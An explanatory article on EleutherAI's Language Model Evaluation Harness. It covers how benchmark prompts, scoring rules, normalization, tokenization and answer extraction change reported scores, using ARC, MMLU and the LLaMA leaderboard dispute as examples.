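# EleutherAI's lessons from three years of maintaining the Language Model Evaluation Harness

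## The evaluation harness, the paper and how a benchmark run works

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, is an open-source software library for running many benchmarks on many language models through one interface. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or texts with a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the harness, and in May 2024 its maintainers wrote up what they had learned from the work. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains how two research groups can test the same model on the same benchmark, make no mistakes, and still publish different scores. The maintainers posted a heavily rewritten version on 31 May 2026.

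Researchers use benchmark scores to decide which methods to adopt and which to drop, and they can mistake a difference caused by the test setup for a difference between models.

### EleutherAI and the origin of the harness

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server, first called LibreAI. OpenAI had just unveiled GPT-3 without releasing the model or its training data. According to EleutherAI (2021), a few hobbyists with access to specialised AI chips set out to build an open equivalent, not expecting to get far. They published a training dataset, the Pile, on New Year's Day 2021, followed by the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J later that year and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Anyone could watch the work or join in. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, knew of no other major research lab that worked mainly in public. The volunteers could not keep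 this up alongside full-time jobs, and in early 2023 EleutherAI became a research institute funded by donations and grants.

The harness is nearly as old as the group. Ecosyste.ms' *lm-eval*, an index entry that copies GitHub's records, dates the code repository to 28 August 2020. Biderman and colleagues say in a footnote that they built the harness in 2021. Both dates can be right, since a repository often exists for months before its software is useful. The "three years" of experience in the 2024 version of the paper evidently count from 2021.

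EleutherAI's researchers said they built the harness out of frustration, because they kept failing to reproduce the results in other people's papers and struggled to run new evaluations of their own. They were also trying to match GPT-3 and needed a way to check whether they had. When EleutherAI released GPT-J, for instance, it announced that the model performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size.

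When EleutherAI first announced GPT-NeoX-20B, a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the stored model had hurt its performance, and the announcement reported that it did worse on standard benchmarks than a smaller rival, FairSeq Dense 13B. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper that followed used correct numbers, but EleutherAI was still getting questions about the model's supposedly disappointing results long afterwards. Around the same time, two of the harness paper's lead authors, Hailey Schoelkopf and Lintang Sutawika, came to EleutherAI through BigScience, a large open research collaboration.

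According to EleutherAI's July 2024 package description, *lm-eval*, hundreds of papers had used the harness and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, ran it internally. It was also the software behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. That use probably mattered most, because a default setting in the harness could now affect the rank of every model on a widely read list.

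### One question, from dataset to score

A language model takes a string of text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a character. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other tokens in its vocabulary. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Software can also compute the probability the model gives to existing text without generating any, as in much multiple-choice testing.

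Two multiple-choice benchmarks serve as the paper's main examples. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, dates from 2018 and takes its questions from standardised science tests; it comes in an Easy and a Challenge set. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, dates from 2020 and has four-option questions sorted by subject. Here is what the harness does with an invented question of the ARC kind, using its standard ARC settings:

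1. It loads an item from the dataset. The item holds a question ("Which planet is closest to the Sun?"), the possible answers (Venus, Mercury, Mars, Earth) and a label for the correct one.
2. It fills in a prompt template. For ARC this is the word "Question:", the question itself, and on a new line "Answer:". The four options do not appear.
3. It sends the model four requests, one per option. Each asks for the log-likelihood of that option after the prompt, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to those words.
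4. It gets back four numbers, say −2.9 for Venus, −0.7 for Mercury, −3.4 for Mars and −4.1 for Earth. The number closest to zero marks the most probable answer.
5. It takes Mercury as the model's answer, compares it with the label and records a 1. A wrong answer would get a 0.
6. It repeats this for every question and averages the results. The average is the accuracy that ends up in a paper.

Evaluators can do almost all of these steps differently. MMLU's original procedure differs at the second step. Its prompt lists the four options with the letters A to D, and the harness then compares only the probabilities of the letters. This is the MMLU-style format, while the ARC procedure above is the cloze format. At the fourth step, an evaluator may adjust the numbers for the length of each answer. Evaluators also compute the average differently. MMLU's creators count every question equally, while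 other evaluators average within each subject first, which gives small subjects more weight.

Evaluators also decide whether the prompt should contain solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has none, while a few-shot prompt puts several questions with their correct answers before the real question to show the model the task and the expected form of the answer. A "25-shot" prompt has twenty-five examples. The harness takes them from a set reserved for the purpose if there is one, otherwise from the benchmark's training questions, then from its validation questions, and as a last resort from other questions in the test itself. For MMLU, it takes the first few from the reserved set, so every model gets the same examples.

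### Tasks, models and requests

A Task, one of the harness's two kinds of building block, defines everything specific to a benchmark: where the data comes from, how to turn an item into a prompt, what kind of output to request, and how to score that output. Most of this fits in a short configuration file, and one file can build on another. For example, the file for ARC's Challenge set has three lines, which import the Easy set's settings and change the names.

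An LM, the other building block, wraps a model. It accepts text and returns either text or a probability, and it hides everything else, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The harness therefore tests a model and its tokenizer as one system. Keeping benchmarks and models separate lets people run a new benchmark on every supported model that can answer its type of request, and run existing benchmarks on a new model without rewriting the benchmarks.

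Tasks and LMs communicate through three types of request.

| Request | What the model receives | What comes back | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | A prompt and a given continuation | The log-likelihood of that continuation | Multiple-choice questions, as in ARC and MMLU |
| Perplexity | A whole text, with no question | A measure of how well the model predicts the text, token by token | Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles |
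| Generation | A prompt and a condition for stopping | Text that the model writes | Problems where the model has to produce its own answer |

Not every model supports all three. Many companies offer their models only through an API, a paid connection to the company's servers, and Biderman and colleagues point out that popular APIs often withhold token probabilities or heavily restrict access to them. Generation may then be the only option. To compare such a model with an open one, an evaluator has to use generated answers for both or else compare two different measurements.

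Biderman and colleagues describe the harness's job as "orchestration". Before it existed, a researcher who wanted a thorough comparison had to rewrite each benchmark from its paper, probably with small deviations, or install and debug dozens of separate tools. The harness puts the benchmarks in one place without recommending particular ones, which Biderman and colleagues contrast with later collections that prescribe a set of tests. They acknowledge that they mostly leave aside validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures anything useful in the real world. The harness is designed to make measurement consistent, whether or not the benchmark is a good one.

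That neutrality has limits, though. Users choose whether to run ARC, but the harness comes with a default for how it runs, and most users probably never change the defaults. "Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models" states that easy defaults are meant to guide users towards good practice.

### The Key Problem

Answers that a model writes in its own words are hard to check automatically, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Asked which planet is closest to the Sun, a model might write "Mercury", "It's Mercury, at about 58 million km", or "the smallest of the eight planets". All three are correct, but a program that looks for the word "Mercury" rejects the third, and would accept "certainly not Mercury". A better program has to recognise when two wordings mean the same thing, and the best tools for that "are the very models we are seeking to evaluate".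 Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem and trace many of the field's odd practices back to it.

The most common way around this problem is to restrict the possible answers. In a multiple-choice test, the correct option is known and nothing needs interpreting, so scoring is easy and exact. But the test is less like ordinary use, since ranking four given answers is a different skill from producing one. A milder restriction lets the model write freely, then searches the text for a known answer by pattern matching. This misses correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the score reflects both what the model knows and how well it follows the required format.

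Evaluators can also use software to judge free text. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. They cost almost nothing to run, and in theory anyone can reproduce them, but shared words are a poor measure of shared meaning. A newer approach uses another language model as the grader. This handles paraphrase far better, but it is still subject to the Key Problem because the grader, like the model under test, is a language model and makes errors of its own. It also doesn't make scores reproducible, because they now depend on the grading model as well.

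Human experts could in principle judge whether a model's answers are correct, but careful human studies are slow, and paying people fairly makes them too expensive for smaller research groups. People also make biased judgements, particularly about whether a long answer is factually accurate. Training the judges helps reduce this bias but adds to the cost.

Some fields largely avoid this problem. A program can check whether a chess game is over or run generated code against a set of tests, and mathematics often allows similar checks. These checks may still miss unusual cases, as when faulty code passes every test. For most questions in ordinary language, an evaluator has to choose an imperfect method, and two evaluators can reasonably choose different ones.

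### Benchmarks older than the models they test

One might expect the creators of a benchmark to have settled such choices. Often they could not have, because the models of today did not exist. Many well-known benchmarks come from a time when researchers first trained a model further on the benchmark's own training questions and then had it choose from a fixed list of labels. Few-shot prompting became standard with GPT-3 in 2020, and chat came later still. Biderman and colleagues set a selection of prominent benchmarks on a timeline and found that common practice now departs from the original paper for all of them except MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems. (MMLU's published procedure did not spare it a later dispute over scores.)

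ARC's creators wrote no prompt for a model like GPT-3, so OpenAI's researchers devised the cloze format when they tested GPT-3 on the benchmark, and others copied them. For LAMBADA, a 2016 benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, even the data now circulates in two versions, because the researchers behind GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, cleaned up the text. Neither benchmark has an authoritative procedure against which to check a new implementation.

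The harness deals with this by convention, following the benchmark's own paper if it describes a usable prompt, and otherwise the first paper that turned the benchmark into a prompted task. ARC's default, for example, follows OpenAI because OpenAI was the first to turn ARC into a prompted task. The convention is sensible and makes results comparable among people who accept it, but it does not make the chosen procedure the right one.

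### The 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper

The 2024 version largely serves to formally introduce a tool that people had already used for years. It lists the difficulties of evaluation and some recommended practices, then presents the library and a set of case studies. The 2026 version devotes its main text to the lessons and moves the description of Tasks, LMs and requests to an appendix. It also adds a section on commercial incentives and access to models.

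Access to models was already a problem in 2024. Companies had published scores for models they never released, such as Google's PaLM, and other researchers could only copy those scores or leave the models out. A model behind an API may differ from the one in the published paper, and its owner can withdraw it at any time. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024, which the paper estimates made at least hundreds of studies impossible to reproduce. Some companies offer only a chat product with personalisation, safety filters and tools. Testing the product measures all of these together with the model, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the score is due to the model itself. Incentives make this worse, because a company that sells a model usually also chooses the prompts and settings behind the scores it advertises.

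The rewrite left the central experiment unchanged. The experiment compares prompt formats on ARC and MMLU using five models released in 2022 and 2023: GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama-2-7B, Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The configuration files in the appendix are for version 0.4.2 of the harness, although EleutherAI had released *lm-eval 0.4.12* on 11 May 2026, less than three weeks before the new text. The results can still show that question format changes scores, but measuring the size of the effect in current models would require a new run.

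## How a model's answer is turned into a score

For a multiple-choice question, the harness scores each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of m tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log p(token m | prompt, tokens 1 to m−1)

For a multiple-choice question, the harness takes the log probability the model assigns to each token of an answer option, given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens, and adds these up. The option with the highest sum counts as the model's choice.

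One run of the model over the prompt and an answer produces all the terms in that answer's sum, because a language model predicts the next token at every position in its input. The same run shows whether the model would have written that answer if it had always chosen the most probable token. One run is enough for all the options if they are single tokens, like MMLU's letters, but four full-text answers can take four runs.

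### Why length matters

Raw sums of log probabilities tend to favour short answers. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0 and an extra token can't raise the sum. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, a two-token answer has a probability of 1 in 4 and a six-token answer has a probability of 1 in 64, whatever the answers mean.

Normalization is meant to correct this. Leo Gao, one of the harness's developers, set out the options in a 2021 blog post for EleutherAI. The simplest is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, which needs no further runs of the model. OpenAI did this for most tasks when it tested GPT-3. But the result depends on the tokenizer. Two models could give the same probability to every string and still get different scores because one splits the text into more tokens. The harness leaves this score out for that reason.

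The harness instead divides an answer's log-likelihood by its length in bytes. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. An answer has the same number of bytes for every model, and this method needs no further runs either. The harness reports the resulting accuracy as acc_norm, next to the unadjusted acc.

The third method, mutual information, corrects for how probable an answer is in general. It subtracts the answer's log-likelihood without the question from its log-likelihood with the question, so a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common. Scoring the answers without the question takes extra runs, and the evaluator has to decide what to put in the question's place. Biderman and colleagues list three options: an empty string, a marker for the start of a text, and a placeholder such as "Answer:". OpenAI used the method for ARC and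 two other benchmarks, and the only reason Gao could find was that it improved the scores.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Raw log-likelihood | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | **−4.0** | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| B | 6 | 24 | −6.6 | **−1.10** | −0.275 |
| C | 5 | 30 | −6.0 | −1.20 | **−0.20** |

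Raw scoring picks A, per-token scoring picks B and per-byte scoring picks C. If the correct answer is C, the model gets the point under acc_norm and loses it under acc. A paper that reports "accuracy" from the harness without naming the variant has left out something a reader needs. (In the MMLU-style format the problem disappears, since all the letters are equally long.)

None of these rules is right in general. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. The paper's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes each option's probability using an explicit assumption about the typical length of answers. It showed less length bias than either standard method and needs no extra runs.

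Mutual information has a mixed record too. One argument for normalizing is that a model may split its probability between wordings such as "bath" and "bathtub", only one of which is on the list, and so look worse than it is. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this on six models and three datasets in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Putting the options and even one solved example in the prompt removed the split in most cases. For some models, normalization left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that, in models that also take images, length normalization and mutual information both helped when the right answer was short and hurt when it was long, the opposite of what one would expect from dividing by length. The average gains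 were small or negative.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of scoring choices. It tests them on 26 models of 2 billion parameters each, saved at 11 points during training, and judges them by whether the scores rise as training goes on, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. Dividing by characters, which for English is nearly the same as dividing by bytes, had a small advantage, winning 55% of its comparisons. Mutual information was best at separating the small models from chance but worst at showing steady improvement, and on three larger models it was no longer best at separating models from chance.

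Qian and colleagues also scored six Norwegian models under two complete setups, and the rankings largely reversed. The training data that came first under one setup came last under the other. But normalization was only one of five differences between the setups.

### Where the prompt ends and the answer begins

The formula assumes that software can split the prompt and the answer into tokens separately and then join them. Often the tokenizer would have split the joined text differently. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The prompt is "natural language processin" and the continuation is "g". No other next letter makes sense, yet the model gave "g" a probability of 0.002. In the model's training data, the tokenizer had always turned "processing" into a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and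 "in" were strong evidence that the word was not "processing".

Many benchmarks could end a prompt with a space, which is like ending it in the middle of a word. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so in running text the model normally processes " Mercury" with its space. A prompt that ends in "Answer: ", with a trailing space, separates the space from the word. To avoid this, the harness leaves trailing spaces out of its own prompts. If a user's prompt has one, the harness moves it to the front of each answer before scoring.

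*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how much the scores of 15 models depend on how the space between "Answer:" and the answer letter is tokenized. It compared scoring with the space as part of the letter's token and scoring with the space already in the prompt. On MMLU without solved examples, every model did better when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points and were statistically significant for all but two models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%.

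The position of the space changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% when it was attached to the answer letter. The largest effect was on another benchmark, HellaSwag, where Qwen gained over 11%. Attaching the space to the letter also made the models' confidence match their accuracy better in most cases. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the accuracy gain shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

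The harness follows the convention that performed better, but its rule about spaces only helps where spaces separate words. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that between 14% and 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. German compounds and punctuation in computer code cause the same problem. When they asked models to repeat a sentence and cut the prompt off at such a boundary, accuracy fell by 60 to 95 percentage points, and larger models did no better. These figures come from a simple repetition task, so they don't measure how much a Chinese or German benchmark score would change. They suggest, though, that evaluators working in those languages should check for themselves where their prompts are cut.

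### Perplexity and bits per byte

For whole texts without questions, the usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens) / (number of tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. But the average is per token, so it has the same problem as per-token normalization. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions.

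Bits per byte removes this dependence by spreading the total over the bytes of the text:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

A model with a perplexity of 10 whose tokens average 4 bytes scores 0.83 bits per byte, because log₂(10) is 3.32 and a quarter of that is 0.83. A second model with a perplexity of 12 whose tokens average 5 bytes scores 0.72, because log₂(12) is 3.58 and a fifth of that is 0.72. The second model predicts the text better, despite its higher perplexity. The harness reports bits per byte, perplexity per word and perplexity per byte, all of which can be compared across tokenizers. (The 2026 version of the harness paper also prints a longer formula for bits per byte, with an extra minus sign that would make every result negative.)

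Scores on long documents depend partly on a model's context length, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The harness splits a document that exceeds this limit into separate windows and adds up the results. The model's first predictions in each window are poor because it has almost no preceding text to use. A model with a limit of 2,048 tokens needs three windows for a 4,500-token document, while a model with a limit of 8,192 needs only one, so some of the second model's advantage would come from the way the text was split.

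Overlapping windows reduce the penalty. The evaluator moves the window forward by, for example, 512 tokens at a time and scores only the new ones, so most tokens have plenty of text before them. With a 2,048-token window, this takes up to four times as many runs. The harness keeps separate windows because they need less compute and give everyone a standard procedure, and Biderman and colleagues note that the distortion shrinks as context lengths grow. Separate windows are reasonable for comparing models with similar context limits, but they are a poor choice for comparing an old short-context model with a new long-context one.

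### Getting an answer out of free text

When the model writes its own answer, the evaluator first has to decide how the software picks each token. The software can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random from the model's distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours probable tokens, and settings such as top-k and top-p exclude improbable ones. These choices can all change the score, so Biderman and colleagues want evaluators to report them.

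The evaluator also needs a rule for when to stop the model's output. The harness's version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once stopped it at the first colon. A model that began with "Here is the solution:" would have lost the point because its output ended before it gave a number. Hugging Face had copied this version for its leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the results. After EleutherAI changed the rule, the leaderboard kept the old one for a while because Hugging Face didn't have the computing power to re-run more than 6,000 models at once.

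The harness then extracts the answer from the model's output, usually with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. These steps are called Filters, and a benchmark can chain any number of them. A pattern may fit one model's usual answer format better than another's, and readers can't tell a wrong format from a wrong answer without the extraction code or the model's outputs.

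In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) measured how often this goes wrong. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks, with four kinds of prompt: the bare question, a request to reason step by step, a required answer format, and five solved examples. Four people then read 1,000 of the responses to MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and recorded which option the model had chosen, if any.

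The table shows how well each automatic method agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A score of 100 means perfect agreement. The "First letter" method takes the most probable letter after "Answer:" and ignores the written response. xFinder-Llama is a language model trained to extract answers.

| Prompt | Regular expressions | First letter | xFinder-Llama | Between human readers |
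|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | not applicable | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Required format | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five solved examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

People had little trouble with any of the prompts, while the automatic methods got worse as the models wrote more freely. With step-by-step reasoning, the regular expressions found no answer in 8.2% of responses, against 0.6% with a required format. The choice of method can change a conclusion about the models. On MMLU-Redux, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference when answers were scored using regular expressions (57.6% accuracy, against 57.8% for the bare question), but it helped slightly when they were scored using xFinder (60.3% against 59.7%).

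Requiring a format makes answers easy to extract, but it may lower accuracy. On science and mathematics questions, the models' accuracy as measured by xFinder was 47.2% when they reasoned first and 43.6% when they had to follow the format. On humanities questions, the two prompts did equally well.

xFinder has problems of its own. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line gave another, which their human readers had treated as no valid answer. xFinder-Llama flagged 1.9% of them. Given deliberately ambiguous responses, the extractors often supplied a letter anyway, and the letters xFinder-Llama supplied were mostly correct. It was apparently solving the question itself, so a model under test could get credit for the extractor's knowledge. This is the Key Problem again, in a tool designed only to read off a letter. All eight models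 were small, and larger ones may follow formats more reliably.

Reasoning models, which write out a long trace of intermediate steps before the answer, make extraction even harder. A trace may name and reject several options, and an extraction pattern can pick up a rejected one. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, most benchmarks expect a response to contain only the final answer. Since July 2025, the harness has had an option to remove the trace before scoring, which requires the user to give the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The option works with three of the programs that the harness can use to run models, according to the August 2025 release notes in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025).

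### Log-likelihood or generation

Log-likelihood scoring avoids all of this. It is usually the better choice for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and may ramble when asked to write an answer, even if they give the right one a high probability. Log-likelihoods also allow finer measurement than right or wrong. Qian and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer was a far better guide to progress than accuracy in their 2-billion-parameter models, where it was the better measure in 93% of its comparisons. This probability can rise for a long time before it exceeds that of the other answers, and accuracy does not reflect that rise. On the three larger models the figure was 63%, so the advantage probably matters most early in training.

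However, restricting a model to a fixed set of answers can create shortcuts. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Many of its wrong answers paraphrase each other because they were written to be compared with free text. The multiple-choice version had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. The original method scored each answer by log-likelihood without showing the model the list. Later evaluators put all the options in the prompt, so a model could rule out the answers that meant the same thing and choose the odd one out without knowing the truth.

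The creators have since released a version in which each question has one right and one wrong answer, similar in form and length. Models performed much the same on both versions, and nearly all scored higher with two options, so the creators concluded that models had mostly not used the shortcut. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, since guessing gets 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six. The creators still recommend the new version, in case future models use the shortcut.

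Generation is closer to how people use language models, and it is the only method that tests the reasoning of a model that reasons before answering. The letter a model favours at the start is often not the one it gives after writing, as the low first-letter agreement in the table above shows (74.7 on the bare question). For chat and reasoning models, a log-likelihood score may therefore describe behaviour that users never see.

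The model's owner often determines the scoring method by deciding whether to provide log-probabilities. The documentation for EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) lists OpenAI's chat interface and Anthropic's interfaces as providing none, so the harness can run only generation tasks on them. Some evaluators therefore mix methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark run with the harness, scored open models by length-normalized log-likelihood and closed models by the text they generated.

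Using generation for every model avoids mixing two measurements, but it puts open base models at a disadvantage because they may fail just by answering in the wrong format. Evaluators can at least estimate that effect by scoring the open models both ways.

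## How prompt wording and code differences change results

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues tested how much the question format alone can change a score. They ran their five models on ARC's Challenge set and MMLU, using two formats for each benchmark and no solved examples. Switching formats required changing two lines in a configuration file.

For ARC they compared the cloze format with the MMLU-style format. For MMLU they compared the MMLU-style format with a hybrid, which lists the lettered options in the prompt but scores their full texts. Here is the planet question from earlier in all three formats, with slashes for line breaks:

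| Format | Prompt | What the harness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? / Answer: | Venus, Mercury, Mars, Earth |
| MMLU-style | Which planet is closest to the Sun? / A. Venus / B. Mercury / C. Mars / D. Earth / Answer: | A, B, C, D |
| Hybrid | Same as MMLU-style | Venus, Mercury, Mars, Earth |

The next table gives the accuracies in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

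| Model | ARC, cloze | ARC, MMLU-style | MMLU, MMLU-style | MMLU, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 ± 2.8 | 26.6 ± 2.5 | 24.5 ± 0.7 | 27.6 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 ± 2.8 | 42.8 ± 2.8 | 41.3 ± 0.8 | 39.8 ± 0.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 ± 2.8 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 25.4 ± 0.7 | 29.1 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 ± 2.9 | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 2.2 | 67.1 ± 0.7 | 59.7 ± 0.8 |

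Listing the options in the prompt raised Mistral-7B's ARC score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about chance level. GPT-NeoX-20B also fell to chance, and Llama-2-7B's score barely changed. The two weaker models had probably not learned to connect a letter with the answer printed next to it, so their scores couldn't reflect their knowledge of science. On MMLU, they did slightly better when the harness scored the full text of each answer, while Mistral-7B lost ten points.

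Stronger models do better when they see the answer options partly because some ARC questions make little sense without them. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as an option. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions, and it classed 31% of the Challenge set and 21% of the Easy set as hard to answer without seeing the other options.

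### When the ranking changes

Within each benchmark, the prompt format hardly affects the order of these five models. The only change is on ARC, where Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B swap places, and their MMLU-style scores are 0.7 points apart, well within the margin of error. But the gaps between models change a lot. Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B on ARC by 6.6 points in the cloze format and by 29.6 points in the MMLU-style format.

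The serious mistakes come from comparing one model's cloze score with another's MMLU-style score. If one paper reported Mistral-7B's ARC score in the MMLU-style format (72.4%) and another reported Mixtral-8x7B's in the cloze format (56.7%), the smaller model would appear to be far ahead. When both models are tested in the same format, Mistral-7B trails by 7 to 9 points. Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, because they only cover the uncertainty from the sample of questions.

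In Borchmann's tests of 12 models on ARC-Challenge, the ranking changed when the prompts included the answer options. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64% to 93%, and Qwen 14B rose from last place to fifth. Three of the 12 models had solved examples in their prompts, but Qwen still rose from last to third among the other nine. So a prompt format can change a ranking even when every model gets the same one, depending on which models are compared.

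### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard ran the harness, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published. Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through both programs and a third one from HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, Stanford's collection of benchmarks. Its blog post, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, sets out how the three differed:

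| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence naming the subject | Yes | Yes, with an extra space | No |
| Added labels | None | "Question:" | "Question:" and "Choices:" |
| What counts as the model's answer | The most probable of the four letters | The letter the model writes | The most probable full answer |

All three put five solved examples in the prompt. They gave these MMLU scores, in per cent:

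| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B scored about 4 points higher than LLaMA-65B in the harness, but 7 or 8 points lower in the other two implementations. The choice of implementation therefore determined which model looked like the best open one at the time.

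HELM's rule is stricter than the original's. If a model's most probable next word is "Zygote", HELM marks the answer wrong, while the original code ignores that word and compares only the four answer letters. Yet their scores never differ by more than 2.4 points, probably because the solved examples had taught the models to reply with a letter. The small wording differences between those two prompts can't have mattered much either. The harness's results therefore most likely differ mainly because it scores full answers. This fits the 2024 experiment, where scoring full answers also raised weak models' scores and lowered those of strong models.

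Hugging Face describes LLaMA-65B's gap as a "30% difference". This figure is relative, since 63.7 is about 30% more than 48.8. The gap is 15 percentage points.

The scoring rule may not explain all of it. In the leaderboard's forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users reported that the harness had also been splitting text into tokens in a way that hurt LLaMA models. One user estimated that newer code, which fixed this, raised LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. Hugging Face's comparison doesn't separate the two causes. (The descriptions of the old rule don't quite agree, either. Hugging Face says the harness scored each letter together with its text, while Biderman and colleagues describe the older versions as scoring the text alone.)

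Contributors then changed the harness to score the letters, as the original code did, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard. EleutherAI's notes on the benchmark, titled *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, list the change as version 1 of the task. The teams behind GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon had used the hybrid format when they released their models. The harness used that format at the time, so there is no reason to suspect that they chose it for the higher scores it gave their models.

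### Averages and odd questions

Evaluators can agree on whether each answer is correct and still report different overall scores. Suppose a benchmark has two subjects, one with 100 questions and one with 1,500, and a model gets 80% of the first and 40% of the second right. It answered 680 of 1,600 questions correctly, or 42.5%. If the evaluator averages the two subject scores instead, the result is 60%.

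The difference between averaging over subjects and averaging over questions is usually much smaller on MMLU itself, which has 57 subjects. Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B* gives averages over subjects of 66.7%, 79.3% and 85.2% for the three sizes of Llama 3.1. The averages over questions in Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* are 65.6%, 79.0% and 85.4%. The two methods differ by about a point at most here, and neither always gives the higher score, but a point can separate neighbours on a leaderboard. The choice of method can also waste the time of people trying to reproduce a score. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged over subjects, and a user who couldn't get the displayed score from the harness's output asked how Hugging Face had processed it (ykoreeda, 2023, *MMLU reproducibility issue*).

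Irregularities and errors in individual questions can also change results. Most ARC questions have four options labeled A to D, but a few have three or five, and some use numbers instead of letters. Code that assumes four lettered options will crash on these questions, skip them or score them wrongly. In HumanEval, OpenAI's set of Python programming problems, one problem's description gives 15 as the median of six numbers whose median is 8. An evaluator who corrects the mistake is running a slightly different benchmark from those who leave it in.

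### What papers leave out

Papers rarely describe their evaluations in enough detail for others to repeat them. According to Biderman and colleagues, even the prompts that papers print are often wrong, or so tidied up for readers that they are hard to match to the code. In one small example, their own appendix prints a configuration file for MMLU in its "original style", but the file omits the original prompt's opening sentence, which names the subject.

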